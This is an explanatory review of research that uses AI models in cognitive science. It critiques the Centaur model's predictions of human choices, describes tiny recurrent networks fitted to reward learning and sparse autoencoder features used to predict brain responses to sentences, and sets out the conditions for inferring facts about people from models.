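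Researchers tested Centaur by having it predict a person's next choice from their earlier ones, using people who were not in its training data. Its score was the average of $-\log p$, where $p$ is the probability it assigned to the choice the person made. Lower scores are better.

| Test | Centaur | Llama | Specialised cognitive models |
|---|---|---|---|
| New participants in familiar experiments | 0.44 | 0.58 | 0.56 |
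| Familiar task with a new story | 0.51 | 0.63 | 0.61 |
| Slot-machine task with three machines | 0.42 | 0.62 | 0.98 |
| Logical reasoning | 1.65 | 1.92 | None |

A score of 0.44 means that Centaur typically assigned a probability of 64 per cent to the person's actual choice, compared with 57 per cent for the cognitive models. Centaur beat these models in all but one experiment. Its logical reasoning result is less impressive. The questions were based on an American law school test whose questions usually have five options. If these also had five, assigning each option equal probability would score $\log 5 \approx 1.61$, slightly better than Centaur.

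*Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind* (Namazova, Brondetta and colleagues, 2025) points out that the comparison is also somewhat unfair to the cognitive models. Psychologists usually fit such a model to each person separately. A model with one set of parameters for everyone assumes that everyone learns at the same rate, while Centaur can use a person's earlier choices to adjust to them.

Fine-tuning also brought the model's activations closer to brain activity. In 94 people who did a decision task in a scanner, Centaur's activations predicted brain activity better than Llama's did, although Centaur's training included no brain data. In five people who read sentences, the correlation improved by only 0.007, and the improvement was not significant at any single layer.

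### Predicting choices and generating them

A model can predict a person's next choice well and still behave nothing like that person when it makes the choices itself. Suppose someone chooses machine A 50 times, notices that it has stopped paying, and then chooses machine B 50 times. A model that always predicts that the person will repeat their last choice gets 98 of the 99 choices after the first right, but it never switches machines when it plays the game itself.

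Namazova and colleagues therefore had Centaur play three games with its own earlier choices as input. In one, the better of two slot machines became the worse after 50 trials. Centaur adapted only weakly, and in some runs it kept choosing the same machine. Llama adapted better, although it was worse at predicting choices. This result shows that Centaur can fail to adapt, but it is weaker evidence about how Centaur's behaviour differs from humans', because the comparison data came from a simple learning model rather than from people.

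The horizon task is a better test because the comparison data came from people. Participants make four instructed choices between two machines, then either one or six free choices. With six, they more often try the machine that seems worse, since they have time to use what they learn. Centaur did not reproduce this effect, although the task was in its training data. It also did badly on the Wisconsin Card Sorting Test, which was not in its training data. This test requires people to work out a rule for sorting cards and notice when it changes. Centaur was much more likely than people to keep following old rules and to abandon correct ones.

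Binz and colleagues had reported success in their own simulations of the horizon task. Centaur earned 54.1 points on average, compared with 52.8 for people, and explored uncertain options to a similar degree. Both sets of results can be right, because a model that explored equally in short and long games could match the human averages and still lack the horizon effect. The test for equal rewards also allowed a difference of up to 3 points, about as large as the standard deviation among people. Psychologists designed the task to measure the horizon effect, so the failure to reproduce it matters more than the similar averages.

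### Shortcuts and missing human limits

In *Centaur: A model without a theory* (2025), Bowers, Puebla and colleagues object that Centaur lacks the most basic limits of human cognition and behaves implausibly after simple changes to an experiment. Critics quoted in O'Grady's *Researchers claim their AI model simulates the human mind. Others are skeptical* (2025) said it recalled far more digits than people can and gave impossibly fast reaction times. Its training data included a digit-span experiment, but a transformer has access to every digit in its input. Learning to predict people's answers on lists of ordinary length evidently didn't give it a human memory limit.

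Another objection is that Centaur may have learned a shortcut. According to Serre and Pavlick, it sometimes predicts choices accurately without any information about the task, using only patterns in the sequence of choices. People often repeat their last choice, so a model that sees C, C, C can do fairly well by predicting C. If Centaur works mostly like this, researchers who study its internals will find a detector of repeated key presses and learn nothing about how people weigh rewards. *Centaur May Have Learned a Shortcut that Explains Away Psychological Tasks* develops this objection, and *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?* (2025) argues that the model's basic weakness is in understanding instructions.

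The objection is serious, but it doesn't show that Centaur fails to use the task description when it has one. People also tend to repeat their choices, and a good model should reproduce that. The important measurements are how much accuracy Centaur loses without the task description and whether the loss is largest on trials where a change in the task should change people's choices.

*Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) complains more generally that Binz and colleagues treat similar outputs as enough for human-like cognition. Their own Centaur paper is more modest on one point, since it leaves turning the model into a theory of cognition as the next step. When it appeared, Binz also said that other researchers needed to validate Centaur (Whalen, *Groundbreaking new AI trained on psychology studies can predict human behavior*). Neither statement rebuts the evidence about the horizon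 task or shortcuts.

### A hypothesis from the predictions alone

Binz and colleagues did use Centaur to develop a hypothesis about people, but without looking inside it. In the experiment they chose, people compared two products that four experts of differing reliability had rated. The language model DeepSeek-R1 read the data and suggested that people choose the product with more positive ratings and use the most reliable expert only to break ties. Binz and colleagues then looked for choices that Centaur predicted well and this rule did not. One looked like this:

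| Expert's reliability | Product A | Product B |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | Positive | Negative |
| 80% | Negative | Positive |
| 70% | Negative | Positive |
| 60% | Positive | Positive |

The rule predicts B, which has three positive ratings, but the participant chose A. In all the choices the researchers found, a more reliable expert outweighed a larger number of positive ratings. They replaced the strict rule with a weighted average of the two considerations. This improved the fit score from 181.7 to 71.7 (lower is better), about the same as Centaur's 72.5.

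This use of Centaur is easier to defend than a claim about its mechanism, because Centaur only has to show which choices are predictable. Psychologists can then test the new rule on people, regardless of how Centaur made its predictions. Binz and colleagues suggest using sparse autoencoders and attention maps to study its internal workings.

### Networks small enough to read

Centaur has 70 billion parameters, which makes its mechanism hard to find. *Discovering cognitive strategies with tiny recurrent neural networks* (Ji-An, Benna and Mattar, 2025) instead fits recurrent networks with only one to four units to the choices of individual people and animals in six reward-learning tasks. Each network carries a few numbers forward from one trial to the next and updates them after each outcome. These networks often predicted the choices better than classical cognitive models and about as well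 as much larger networks.

With one unit, researchers can draw the whole strategy as a graph. The standard model of reward learning updates the value $V$ of an option after a reward $r$ by

$$V \leftarrow V + \alpha(r - V),$$

where $\alpha$ is the learning rate. If $\alpha = 0.5$ and the reward is 1, a value of 0.2 rises by 0.4 and a value of 0.8 rises by 0.1. Plotting the change against the current value gives a straight line. If the same plot for a fitted network bends, the learning rate depends on how strongly the individual already prefers the option, and Ji-An, Benna and Mattar found such patterns. The number of units is informative too. If a second unit doesn't improve the predictions, one number is enough to summarise everything in the past that affects the next choice.

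The graph describes how past outcomes affect choices, but not how a person produces that pattern. Somebody who keeps a running preference and forgets quickly will choose much like somebody who remembers the last three outcomes and compares them. To tell these strategies apart, researchers could ask people to recall recent outcomes, or distract them between trials and see which part of the strategy suffers. The tasks were simple, with few options and clear rewards. Nobody knows whether such small networks could describe how people understand a sentence.

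### Sparse features and brain responses to sentences

For language, researchers have long used the activations of language models to predict brain activity, but a good prediction from thousands of unlabelled numbers says little about what the brain is responding to. Lepori, Kay and Tuckute (2026), in *Interpreting Brain Responses to Language with Sparse Features from Language Models*, replaced these numbers with the features of a sparse autoencoder. They used scans of eight people who listened to 200 varied sentences, three times each, and gave the same sentences to Gemma 2 with 2 billion parameters. They predicted each voxel's response as

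$$\hat y = b_0 + b_s s + \sum_{j \in F} b_j z_j.$$

Here $s$ is the sentence's surprisal (the average of $-\log p$ over its tokens), a common measure of how hard a sentence is to process. Each $z_j$ is a feature's average activation over the sentence, and $F$ is a small set of features selected for the voxel from about 32,000. Including surprisal separately shows whether a voxel responds to anything beyond processing difficulty.

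An average of 18 features per voxel predicted responses to new sentences almost as well as the full activations did. Lepori and colleagues first checked the method on voxels that an earlier study had described. Surprisal was enough to predict responses in voxels that respond to difficult sentences, but features were also needed for the 160 voxels that respond more to abstract sentences. Consistent with that pattern, a feature for places and scenes lowered the predicted response in 156 of these 160 voxels, and one for emotions and relationships raised it in 144.

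Lepori and colleagues then turned to voxels that responded reliably but that the earlier study couldn't explain. A group of 32 shared a set of features about people, including pronouns, relationships and actions. When they searched 1,490 more voxels for the same profile, they found it clearly in five of the eight participants. In those five, 80 per cent of the matching voxels lay in a part of the left temporoparietal junction associated with theory of mind, compared with 23 per cent of voxels that the same features predicted well but in a different pattern. The search had not used location within the left hemisphere, so this overlap is good evidence that the profile reflects something real.

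What it picks out is less clear. The participants had not done a theory-of-mind localizer, so the region's borders came from other people's brains. A sentence can also mention people without requiring anyone to think about their beliefs. Comparing "She wore a green coat" with "She thought the coat was green" would help separate the two.

Lepori and colleagues also asked whether the brain's language network matches broad or fine-grained features. They used an autoencoder that learns its features in nested sets, from general to specific. The 128 most general features predicted the language network's responses better than the other 30,000 or so combined. They take this as evidence of a deeper correspondence between brains and language models than accurate prediction alone would show. But they acknowledge that a voxel averages the activity of hundreds of thousands of neurons, which could hide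 fine distinctions the neurons make.

When Lepori and colleagues repeated the analysis on each half of the sentences, 11 of the 15 most common features were the same in both halves. For a single voxel, though, the lists from the two halves shared only about a fifth to a quarter of their combined features. The results are therefore more reliable for groups of voxels than for individual voxels.

One of the most widely shared features is active on the first token of every sentence. If its activation there is 12 and it is inactive elsewhere, its average is 1.5 for a sentence of 8 tokens and 1 for a sentence of 12. All the sentences had the same number of words, so those with more tokens contained rarer words that Gemma's tokeniser had split. The feature predicts brain activity because its average is lower for sentences with rarer words, which are harder for people. The brain has no tokeniser,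 so this result gives no reason to look there for a unit that marks first tokens.

Lepori and colleagues say that it doesn't matter for their purpose whether the features affect Gemma's behaviour. That is right if they use the features only to describe sentences, but then their results concern which properties of a sentence a brain region responds to, not whether the brain computes those properties the way Gemma does.

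### Conditions for an inference about people

Shah, Warstadt and colleagues (2026), in *On the use of foundation models in cognitive science*, divide the argument from a model to the mind into four stages:

1. Adapt the human task so that the model does an equivalent one.
2. State a linking hypothesis, which specifies what output or internal state of the model corresponds to which human measure.
3. Compare the model with people, especially on the contrasts that distinguish between theories.
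4. Compare different models, or versions of one model with parts removed, to find out what the resemblance depends on.

They consider the linking hypothesis the most important choice, because a model can resemble people under one and not under another. For instance, language models' low typicality scores depended on using the similarity between two embeddings to measure typicality. When models write out their reasoning, some researchers treat the text's length as a counterpart to human response time. This fails if the model's answer is fixed before it starts writing.

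Shah and colleagues cite Centaur as an example of the breadth that makes a chance resemblance less likely. The horizon task illustrates a limit of relying on breadth. Suppose researchers found a direction in Centaur's activations that encodes how many free choices remain and makes the model more likely to try the less familiar machine. They might then propose that people have a similar internal signal.

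The text version of the task would have to make the number of remaining choices as clear to the model as it is to people. The researchers would also have to say what the direction corresponds to, which might be the value a person places on new information or only their knowledge of how long the game is. These differ because a person can know that six choices remain and not care to explore.

The argument currently fails at the comparison with people. If Centaur doesn't explore more in longer games, as Namazova and colleagues found, no direction inside it can explain why people do. Its accurate predictions don't solve this problem, because it is given the person's earlier choices as input.

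If a later model did show the effect, researchers could ablate the direction. Exploration in long games should then fall to its level in short games, while the model should still choose the better machine when only one choice remains. Researchers should also compare the model with a simple one given only the sequence of key presses, which would reveal whether the model relies on a shortcut. Shah and colleagues recommend such statistical baselines alongside established cognitive models.

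Success would show that this model needs the direction to behave like people, but people might behave this way without anything similar. To be evidence about people, the mechanism would have to predict something new about their behavior. For example, the direction might distinguish only between one remaining choice and more than one, in which case the model should explore as much with three choices left as with six. Psychologists could run the three-choice version on people. If people explored less with three choices than with six, they would be using the number of choices differently from the model, however well the model had predicted the original experiment.
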